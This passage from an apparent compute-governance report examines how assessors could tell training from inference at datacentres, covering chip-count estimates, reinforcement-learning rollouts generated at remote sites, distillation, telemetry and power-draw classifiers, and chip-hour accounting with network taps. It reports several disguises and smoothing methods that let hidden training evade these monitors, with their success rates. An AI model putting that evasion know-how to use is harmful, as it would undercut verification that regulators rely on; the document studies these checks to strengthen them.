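Waiting for the network reduces the number of operations the chips perform. Low-communication training can also make each operation less useful. If training in eight groups takes 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same result, the cluster still performs 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, but it needs about 44 days to produce a model as good as an ordinary run of that size. An assessor should include this second loss when estimating how good the resulting model would be, but not when applying a limit stated in FLOP.

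Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that inference performance can improve much more than a chip's raw speed. An operator might therefore double the tokens it serves without changing how much training the cluster could do.

### A procedure for the estimate

1. Count the chips of each type. An inspector's count or the owner's inventory is the best source. Without either, divide the power available to computing equipment by the power each chip needs. A figure for the whole site also covers cooling and other losses, so it can be 1.1 to 1.7 times too high. Not knowing whether the chips are H100s or GB200s adds an error of up to a factor of 1.8.
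2. Find each chip's peak speed in the format the operator would use for training. Data sheets sometimes give a figure for "sparse" arithmetic that is twice as high, and training rarely benefits from it. If the operator might train in 8 bits, calculate that case too.
3. Decide what share of the chips and hours to include. To test a claim that a cluster cannot complete a run, include all of them, since an operator could stop serving. To estimate a likely diversion, use hourly records of the nodes in service. Company-wide splits are a weaker source because they may not match any one site. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company reports how it allocates compute and says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.
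4. Estimate utilisation from an earlier training run on similar machines, or from a short test run. If neither is available, a range of 30% to 50% introduces an error of up to a factor of 1.7. A slow network can push the true value well below that range.
5. Set the length of the run. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, so an old assumption about length may be too short. On the other hand, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) argues that rapid progress in methods favours shorter runs, because a long one misses improvements made after it starts.
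6. Multiply the inputs twice, once with the low values and once with the high ones, and compare both results with the stated run.

For example, suppose an assessor knows only that a serving site has 100 megawatts of power, and wants to estimate how large a training run it could complete in 90 days. In the low estimate, the 100 megawatts is the whole site's power, which leaves 59 megawatts for computing, enough for about 40,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the high estimate, all 100 megawatts is available for computing, enough for about 48,000 GB200s. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they could perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

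The two results differ by a factor of ten. A visit to count the chips and identify their type would narrow the gap by a factor of about three. The rest depends largely on software, which the operator could improve after the inspectors leave, so a claim that the site cannot complete a given run should hold even at the high estimate. On these figures, the operator could barely support that claim for a 10²⁷ run in 90 days, but not for a 10²⁶ run.

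## Serving-type work that feeds training

A cluster can help train a frontier model even if it runs only inference, because developers use inference to produce much of the data their models learn from. Its operator could therefore truthfully call the cluster inference-only while it contributes to training.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide each round of reinforcement learning into four steps. For a model learning to solve mathematics problems, they work as follows:

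1. Generate rollouts. Inference servers running the current weights write several answers to each problem in a batch. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, used 256 prompts per round and 16 answers to each, or 4,096 rollouts.
2. Score them. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs tests if the answer is computer code. Where no program can check the answer, another language model may judge it, which is also inference. In one common version of the method, the software then compares each score with the others for the same problem: advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
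3. Update the weights. The training chips run forward and backward passes over the rollouts. They shift the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
4. Send the new weights back. The inference servers load them and start the next round.

Only the update step changes the weights. The servers that generate rollouts run the same software used to serve users. For INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect used standard inference servers and added commands for loading new weights. Each node worked as an independent server and did not need to synchronise with the others.

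Gholipour and colleagues point out that rollouts still differ from ordinary serving. In the simplest arrangement, a few slow answers can delay the whole round. The token probabilities from the inference servers also have to agree with those from the training software, or the update will be distorted.

### How much of the compute goes into generation

Generation usually takes up a much larger share of the loop than a rough count of the arithmetic suggests. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, so generation would account for a quarter of the total if the trainer used every token once. One reason the measured share is higher is that memory bandwidth slows rollouts, as it does most serving, according to *SortedRL* (2026). Another is that many rollouts use compute but teach the model nothing. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every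 advantage is zero.

Several papers report how particular projects divided work between inference and training. *Olmo 3* (2025) used 20 nodes for inference and 8 for training to produce a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. For the 7-billion-parameter version, inference took about 14 times as much compute as training. *Seer* (2025) timed three production workloads, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) timed a much smaller project. The largest run in the table comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

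| Source | Measure | Share for generation |
|---|---|---|
| Senghaas and colleagues | nodes (44 of 60) | 73% |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | nodes (20 of 28) | 71% |
| *Olmo 3*, 7 billion parameters | compute | about 93% |
| *Seer* | time per round | 63–87% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, second stage | time per round | 81–87% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | time per round | 49–58% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | GPUs (8,576 of 10,496) | 82% |

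These shares of time, chips and FLOP are not interchangeable. They also depend on the length of the answers. Gholipour and colleagues attribute their low figures to the short answers in their test, and cite earlier studies that found 70%, 85% and more than 90%. In the first stage of CantoneseLLM v2's reinforcement learning, generation took 23% of the time for the larger of two models. That share rose to 87% in the second stage, as the model's reasoning grew longer.

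Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model that Reflection AI released in November 2026. Its pre-training used 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks. Its main reinforcement learning run then used GPUs of the same type for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. Generating rollouts took slightly more than half of the GPU time in the two stages combined.

If the 8,576 generating GPUs had been at a separate site, its operator could have called that site inference-only. The site where the weights were updated would have held the other 1,920 GPUs, and an assessor who judged the run's size from that site alone would have underestimated it by a factor of more than five.

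Reinforcement learning is sometimes a smaller part of a project. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning run behind the released model, against about 25,000 for the main phase of continued pre-training. CantoneseLLM v2, by contrast, used 1,697 GPU-hours for the second stage of reinforcement learning and 327 for pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training combined. An assessor therefore needs figures for the project in question, because a typical ratio could be badly wrong.

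### Generating rollouts far from the training cluster

The machines that generate rollouts can be far from the ones that train. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a central cluster to update the weights and volunteers' machines around the world to generate the rollouts. The volunteers had different kinds of hardware and could join or leave during the run. Generation took about 4.5 times as much compute as training.

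Relay servers distributed 62 gigabytes of new weights each round, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 megabits per second. To avoid waiting, the central cluster trained on rollouts generated with weights at least two rounds old. In preliminary tests on a smaller model, delays of up to four rounds did not noticeably harm learning.

Much less data had to travel the other way. Even if all 4,096 answers in a round had been 10,000 tokens long, their text would have taken about 80 megabytes at two bytes per token. A bandwidth cap that exempted model loading would therefore do little to stop this kind of work.

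The resulting model was only slightly better than the one Prime Intellect started from. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The starting model had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The experiment is better evidence that the arrangement works than that it produces large gains.

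Cursor, which makes programming tools, has since used a similar arrangement for a much larger commercial model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference for reinforcement learning on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each training step, Cursor compressed the changes in the weights to a few gigabytes and uploaded them to ordinary cloud storage, and each inference cluster downloaded them separately.

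The model's score on Cursor's own programming benchmark rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. Additional pre-training contributed to that gain, and a company's own benchmark may favour its product. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, the score rose from 65.1% to 73.7% when Cursor ran both models itself. The clusters that generated the rollouts could have counted as inference-only under a literal definition throughout the project.

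### Synthetic data, distillation and research agents

Reinforcement learning leaves at least one clue at the inference site, because the servers keep loading new weights. Beam's servers could do so in 12 seconds. Producing synthetic data, which is model-written text used to train other models, does not leave that clue, because the model can keep the same weights throughout. The training may take place months later at another company.

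Before reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 was fine-tuned on public datasets containing reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528. The datasets in the first stage of this fine-tuning total about 217 billion tokens. A 72-chip node running at 10,000 tokens per second per chip, the speed assumed in the earlier traffic estimate for DeepSeek-R1, could generate that many tokens in three and a half days. A small part of a serving cluster could therefore produce a large training dataset with little effect on the cluster's users.

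Models also help developers choose among existing documents. Reflection AI used judge models to score samples of web pages while designing the filters for Beam's pre-training data.

Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, whose operator may not have agreed to it or even know about it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic's machines were answering requests, as they do for any customer, so a claim that they were used only for serving could have been accurate even though the answers helped to train a competitor's model.

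Developers also distil their own models. Reflection AI trained two specialist versions of Beam, one for reasoning and agent work and one for conversation and safety, then distilled both into a single student model. The student generated answers, and for each one a specialist supplied its probabilities for every possible next token, which the student was trained to match. The specialists' weights did not change during this stage, so the machines running them did only inference.

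Automated research agents contribute less directly. They write code, plan experiments and analyse results, and developers may use this work to improve a training run without adding any of the agents' text to the training data. In a modest example, Reflection AI ran an automated search for the instructions that made a judge model agree best with human ratings, and used the judge to compare candidate versions of Beam.

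The compute used by a research agent would be hard to assign to any one model, since better training code may benefit every model a company builds afterwards. The agent's activity would appear in a log as ordinary inference, so an assessor would have to know who requested the work to recognise it as model development.

### Inference at deployment and inference during training

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord distinguishes two ways to use additional inference. "Inference-at-deployment" means spending more compute on answering a user's request, for example by letting the model reason for longer. "Inference-during-training" means spending more compute to get better results from a model and then training on those results.

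Using more inference at deployment weakens the link between training compute and capability. Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute three- to tenfold, although the gains often level off. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference to match one trained with 10²⁷. A rule with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would then miss a model as capable as those it was meant to cover.

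Ord expects the most capable models still to use large amounts of training compute, so he does not conclude that regulators should abandon training thresholds. He suggests that regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, though this would complicate the rules. They could also rely more on capability tests that give the model a large inference budget.

Inference during training, by contrast, counts towards the European Union's threshold in Ord's account, so using more of it makes a model more likely to exceed the limit. He is concerned that the EU's duties do not apply until a company places the model on the market, so a developer could greatly improve a model for internal use before outsiders learned about it.

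Models could improve rapidly if developers managed to repeat this process, using extra inference to improve a model's performance and then training a new model to match that performance without the extra inference. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Within 36 hours, it had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Ord was unsure whether the method would work for language models, and noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet visibly succeeded with it. He proposes that companies disclose their models' current capabilities and their near-term plans for improving them.

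An assessor cannot always tell Ord's two categories apart by looking at the machines, because the same servers can do both kinds of work. A single answer may belong to both categories if a user reads it and the developer later trains on it. A rule based on training compute would need to specify how to count such cases.

### Chip use that fits neither label

Developers spend a small part of their research compute budgets on the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate shares of 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

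For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took research spending from Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' training FLOP, likely utilisation and rental prices. These inputs are uncertain, particularly for MiniMax's video models. Leaving those models out of the final runs reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%. The percentages are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of actual FLOP could be higher.

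Epoch AI estimates that research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final training runs had the same share of research spending as in 2024, they would have used only about 5% of the company's total compute budget. Roughly 45% would have gone to research that neither served users nor trained a released model. Some of that research consists of small training runs, which a strict serving-only claim would exclude. Generating data and evaluating models are inference, though no user receives the output.

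Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate datacentre team, has questioned the distinction between training and inference. According to The Information, when Oracle's co-chief executive asked him how OpenAI divides its compute, he replied, "Let's stop talking about training versus inference". He said that models would ideally be running, generating samples and training all the time. OpenAI had previously stopped training a model once it reached a certain point.

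Hoeschele was describing an ideal, and he gave no figures. His job is also to secure more computing capacity, so he has a reason to present all of it as useful for improving models. Training and inference can still run on separate chips at any given moment. Beam's developers, for example, used some GPUs to update the weights and others to generate rollouts. His remark is better evidence that OpenAI does not plan its fleet around fixed training and inference categories than that nobody can tell what a particular chip is doing.

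### When the label is still enough

A serving-only label still separates large pre-training runs from other work at the site itself, because proof that no weights changed there rules out pre-training, however the outputs were used. By the 6N rule, Beam's pre-training took 6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, none of which could have run on machines that did only inference.

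A verified label is therefore enough for a rule that covers only where large new models are being pre-trained. It can also be enough when a developer has no access to a strong pre-trained model, because rollouts are of limited use without a capable model to improve. Few developers lack that access now that companies publish the weights of strong models.

A rule meant to cover improvements to existing models would miss some of them if it applied only to new large pre-training runs. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a base model from Z.ai, and Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so neither company had to pre-train a model from scratch. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics test and 69.3% on a programming test, compared with 82.0% and 61.5% for Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model.

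How much this gap matters depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a model. Ord noted that xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, without an obvious large gain, though he called this evidence inconclusive. A year later, Reflection AI reported that Beam kept improving as reinforcement learning continued, with no sign of a plateau. The company chose the tests itself, but the result makes it harder to treat reinforcement learning as a minor addition to pre-training. Someone writing a rule today should assume that a site generating rollouts can contribute substantially to a frontier model.

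### Following the outputs

Request logs, storage records and contracts can show what a cluster's inference is used for, often without revealing the text of prompts or answers. Ordinary serving sends answers to many outside accounts. Rollouts, usually several per prompt, go to a training program or a shared store, and the servers load new weights between rounds. Synthetic data tends to accumulate in bulk in storage belonging to the operator or a few customers. Research agents' work ends up in the developer's code and experiment records.

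No single sign is conclusive. A customer may ask for several answers to one prompt for ordinary reasons, and a developer may save users' conversations now and decide to train on them later. The operator can say how it uses the outputs itself, but it may not know what its customers do with theirs. An assessor should ask about the operator's use and the customers' use separately, and request any contract terms that restrict training on the outputs.

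For each large stream of inference, then, the assessor should ask the operator: what are the outputs for, and where do they go?

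## Detecting training from telemetry and power draw

Request logs and contracts help an assessor only if the operator keeps them honestly. Telemetry, such as readings of power draw, temperature and memory use, depends less on the operator's honesty. It shows how hard a chip is working without revealing the data being processed, and training usually produces patterns in these readings that serving does not.

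### The marks that training leaves

A training step ends with the optimizer update, which mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly before the next step begins. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update distinguishes training from other workloads more clearly than the forward or backward pass does.

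When many chips train a model together, their power draw dips at the same time because they all wait for one another's gradients. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a regular square wave in the power draw of eight nodes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth such swings, a large cluster may shed 80 to 95% of its load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Chips serving a model have no such shared rhythm. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes GPUs that shift rapidly between reading prompts at high power, generating text at lower power and sitting idle.

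The pattern of memory use in a job's first half-minute helps distinguish training from inference, because training has to store gradients and optimizer state. Training also uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference, which is consistent with the extra arithmetic it does.

No single telemetry reading can show whether a chip is training or running inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) examined 286 deliberately difficult inference set-ups on an H100 and found that 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. Detectors therefore look mainly at how readings change over time.

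### When a cloud provider does the measuring

A cloud customer controls the programs it runs, but the provider usually controls the underlying systems and can read the chips' counters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this position for regulation. Providers would keep records of how customers use AI chips, classify large workloads as training or inference, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

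Heim and colleagues concluded, partly from six interviews with providers, that much of the necessary data already exists. Providers know which machines each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for that use. They monitor power and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy, and some also record how busy each chip is. This kind of classification does not require inspecting customers' code or data, which providers normally cannot do.

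The provider would first list the hardware configurations on which a customer could train a frontier model efficiently, which would exclude most customers. It would then collect readings from known jobs on those configurations and use them to set thresholds or build a classifier. Customers who rent such a configuration would declare what they intend to run. The provider would use the thresholds or classifier to check these declarations and would investigate doubtful cases.

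Heim and colleagues noted that earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy, but mostly on standardised jobs that researchers ran themselves. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the idea with nine counters that are standard on Nvidia's GPUs. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its server. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip.

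The test covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop GPU to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each applying simple checks to the readings. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and falsely flagged 3.06% of everything else. Accuracy on undisguised jobs stayed above 99% even for GPU models whose data Rahman and Tajdari had withheld when building the classifier.

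The researchers also developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected every case. A harder and more realistic test withholds one family at a time from training, since a customer may use a new disguise. In this test, mean accuracy was 95.2% for the 18 families that did not exploit inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% for all 20. But accuracy fell below 90% for five families, and to 42.6% for the hardest, a form of light fine-tuning whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

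The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs. Frontier training always uses many chips, so this result favours the provider, but the largest machine in the test had only eight. The inference jobs also did not include serving many users at once, which is what a serving cluster mostly does. The false-positive rate in a commercial datacentre could therefore be quite different from 3.06%.

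### How many alarms are right

Suppose a provider monitors 1,000 machines, of which 10 are training, and classifies one 30-second reading from each. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates:

- training machines found: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10
- other machines falsely flagged: 990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

Only about 10 of the 40 alarms, or a quarter, are right. In general, if p is the share of machines that are training and recall is the share of those that the classifier finds:

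share of alarms that are right = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

In the study itself, 97% of alarms were correct because training made up more than half of the runs. Overall accuracy can mislead even more. A classifier that never raised an alarm would classify 990 of the 1,000 machines correctly, for an accuracy of 99%, but would detect no training.

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

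| Case | Training machines found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading per machine | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| The same, with the hardest disguise | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| Checking only 100 machines, including all 10 that are training | 10 | 3 | 78% |
| Stricter threshold (assumed to find 90% and falsely flag 0.3%) | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Three flags in a row, with independent errors | 10 | almost none | almost 100% |
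| Three flags in a row, with a third of false alarms recurring every time | 10 | 10 | about 50% |

The third case represents the first step in Heim and colleagues' process, setting aside customers whose hardware could not train a frontier model. This step improves the result without changing the classifier, as long as it does not exclude a machine that is part of a large run.

The classifier estimates the probability that each reading comes from training, and the user sets the threshold for an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more training undetected. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a provider would set it higher to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

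Repeated readings can increase or reduce false alarms, depending on how the verifier combines them. If each of the 2,880 half-minute readings in a day could trigger an alarm by itself, a 3.06% error rate would produce about 88 false alarms per machine per day. Requiring three flags in a row would reduce the rate of chance errors to about 3 in 100,000 (0.0306³). But many errors have a lasting cause. A server that processes long prompts all day may look like training in every reading, and more readings of the same kind won't correct the mistake. The provider then has to investigate another way, perhaps by asking the customer what it is running.

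### When the operator owns the machines

An operator that owns its machines also controls the software that reports the counters, so it could send false readings, and a better classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to such an operator only if secure hardware protects the counters, the channel that carries the readings and the monitoring software. Today's GPUs do not provide that protection. A tenant that leases a whole site and runs the underlying systems itself may be in the same position as an owner.

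The verifier can instead measure the chip from outside with its own equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. The traces covered 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The probe took about 10 million readings per second, but accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 per second, so a verifier could probably use cheaper recording equipment.

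Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training under four disguises. On the four models where they measured the slowdown, the disguises cut training throughput by 28% to 69%, enough to stretch a three-month run to roughly four to ten months. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training without having been trained on that disguise. For the fourth, again a form of light fine-tuning, it detected only 48% to 88%, a range that reflects differences between the 17 models. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%, with some additional false alarms on new recordings.

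The main weakness of this evidence is that the inference traces only recorded a model reading prompts, not generating text, which takes up much of a serving cluster's time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One classified all the prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one run of hidden training. The two studies used different recording settings, which may account for part of the failure, but a verifier would face such differences too.

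Kimpson proposes instead that the verifier learn what the declared work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. The verifier records the operator's declared inference on the operator's own machine and fits a model to those recordings, without needing any examples of training. It then scores five-second stretches of current and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches look unfamiliar. In Kimpson's test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

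That false-alarm rate is weak evidence about a busy serving cluster, because the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during the half-hour of inference, but that was too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour. The test also used only one model, with 168 million parameters. A commercial operator may serve many models under changing loads, and the verifier would need recordings of every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. When the recordings were short and came from a single day, it flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

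Recordings that are incomplete or that the operator has tampered with can also make the monitor fail without warning. In one test, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that the monitor works. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible.

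An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip was doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI work. The approach therefore suits an agreement that requires the operator to declare everything it runs. The verifier would treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

External probes require physical access to the servers and protection against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously. A verifier could save money by putting probes on a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips in a large cluster were training, 100 probes would have a 63% chance of covering at least one of them. If 10% were training, the chance would be above 99.9%. These figures assume that the operator cannot choose its training chips to avoid the probes.

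### Timing a chip's answers

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements that would be useful even if the verifier could trust neither the GPU nor its server. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. Other work on the chip competes for the same circuits or memory, so a busy GPU answers more slowly. The verifier can check that the answer is correct without relying on the chip's counters.

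In one version, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that uses the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The delay was clearly visible in a test with a 72-billion-parameter model, which was too large to share the GPU's memory with the data.

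These puzzles measure how busy a GPU is, so they cannot by themselves distinguish training from inference. In these experiments, the workloads that slowed the answers were language models running inference. The memory test occupies most of the memory that serving would need, and running the puzzles continuously uses more power and slows the customer's work. The method is therefore better suited to checking chips that an operator says are idle than chips it says are serving users. Monfared and colleagues did not estimate false-positive or false-negative rates.

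### Measuring a whole site

A meter on a datacentre's main power supply would be easier to install and guard than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests such a meter in simulation. The detector searches for the rhythm of training steps, roughly one per second, and tracks it as they speed up or slow down. In five-minute recordings, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

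The strongest disguise in the study hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. But over a day, a test that accumulates evidence across recordings caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole day. If a verifier monitored 1,000 sites for a day and 10 of them used the disguise, it could expect about nine correct alarms and one or two false ones. Watching for more than a day would have helped little, because in about one run in eight the evidence did not accumulate on average.

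In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, disguised training also took 93% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

The detection rates depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real datacentre. The training part is based on published measurements, but the inference part was devised for the study and not checked against measured power traces. Wilkins and colleagues' method, which generates inference power profiles from measured traces, might provide a better test. Some real inference also has a regular rhythm, particularly large batch jobs and groups of servers that only read prompts, and power-management equipment can produce one too. A verifier would need to learn each site's normal equipment and workloads before trusting an alarm.

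An operator may also have ordinary reasons to smooth out the power pulses from training, since large swings can cause problems for the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that steadies power draw during training. On a real cluster, the software removed the pulses completely. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could also flatten the load without slowing training.

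A steady power trace is not evidence that a site is only running inference, because smoothing software or energy storage can hide the power swings of training. An assessor should ask what smoothing software and storage the site uses. If there is storage, the assessor can measure power between the storage and the chips. This may not help with smoothing software, which changes the power that the chips themselves draw.

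Total energy use is a weaker check than the pattern of energy use over time. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, so the same total energy can correspond to very different amounts of computation. For Nvidia's A100, they calculated that a verifier relying on power readings alone could, in the worst case, miss hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure exceeds 100% because they measure capacity in the number format of the declared work, and hidden work could use a faster format. In an actual test, they hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. Under the most restrictive assumptions, which include the verifier re-running the declared work, the limit on hidden work falls to 5.9% of capacity.

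### Inference that contributes to training

Producing rollouts or synthetic data is inference, so none of these measurements can link it to training. Even a perfect detector would have found no training on the GPUs that generated Beam's rollouts. Frequently loading new weights might show up in memory or network readings, but none of the three studies that measured individual GPUs tested for this.

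A small fine-tuning job can trigger the same training alarm as one machine's part in a frontier run, and many rules would allow the small job. Under a rule that limits large runs, the verifier therefore also needs to know how many chips were involved and for how long.

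## Checking the operator's account of its chip-hours

A telemetry alarm is evidence that some chips were training. A lack of alarms is much weaker evidence that none were, so an operator with a serving-only claim to support has to show what its chips were doing instead. Compute accounting does this by subtracting the work that the verifier has confirmed from the time the chips had available:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

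If the chip-hours left over after the declared work are too few for a prohibited training run, the run cannot have taken place on those chips. This holds only if the count is right, the records are true, and the verifier knows how many chip-hours the declared work really needed. The last condition is the hardest to meet.

### From declaration to verdict

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out several ways to do the accounting, drawing on 18 expert interviews. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a specific design that operators could add to existing datacentres. Combined and applied to a serving cluster, the procedure would run as follows:

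1. Count the chips. Inspectors check each chip's identifier and install cameras to show that nobody adds or removes any. Electricity meters on the servers show when the chips are active.
2. Record the traffic. Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, sit on the links into and out of each group of chips. They turn each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
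3. Declare the work. The operator lists which hashes belong to which job, such as the answer to a particular request.
4. Challenge a sample. The verifier picks hashes at random, perhaps months later, and the operator must produce the data behind them. Substituted data would not match the hash.
5. Re-run the sampled jobs. Computers in a sealed environment at the site repeat each calculation with the declared model and compare the results.
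6. Add up the chip-hours that the verified work explains.

If the operator cannot produce the data, or the data does not match its hash, the operator fails the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how they will investigate.

Scher and Thiergart also propose that operators keep a registry of what their chips do. For a training run, the registry would hold the saved weights, data, settings and random seeds needed to repeat any part of the run. For a serving cluster, it would mainly hold prompts, answers and the identity of the model.

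### Where the taps go

In Cankaya's design, each tapped perimeter encloses a few hundred chips, so a large model and its KV cache can stay inside. The taps cover the ordinary network link, which carries prompts, answers and files.

Taps closer to the chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect them to be very difficult to build. Links between chips carry data at around a terabyte per second, and some are proprietary or sealed into the same package as the chip. Even between servers, where links carry about 100 gigabytes per second, storing everything would fill a one-terabyte disk every 10 seconds, so a tap would have to record a random sample.

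The operator also has reason to distrust a tap, because it handles confidential data and reports to an outsider. Cankaya would use an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre with no electronics, to give the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap of this kind, in which each side's processors check the other's hashes.

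Data could still leave without using the cable, for example as radio signals. Cankaya thinks limiting such hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second is more realistic than eliminating them. At a kilobit per second, sending out DeepSeek-R1's 1.342-terabyte gradient once would take about 340 years, and a gradient a hundredth the size would take more than three. The operator could instead keep newly trained weights inside the perimeter and use them to serve users, but re-running a sample of the answers would show that those answers did not come from the declared model.

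### Why inference does not repeat exactly

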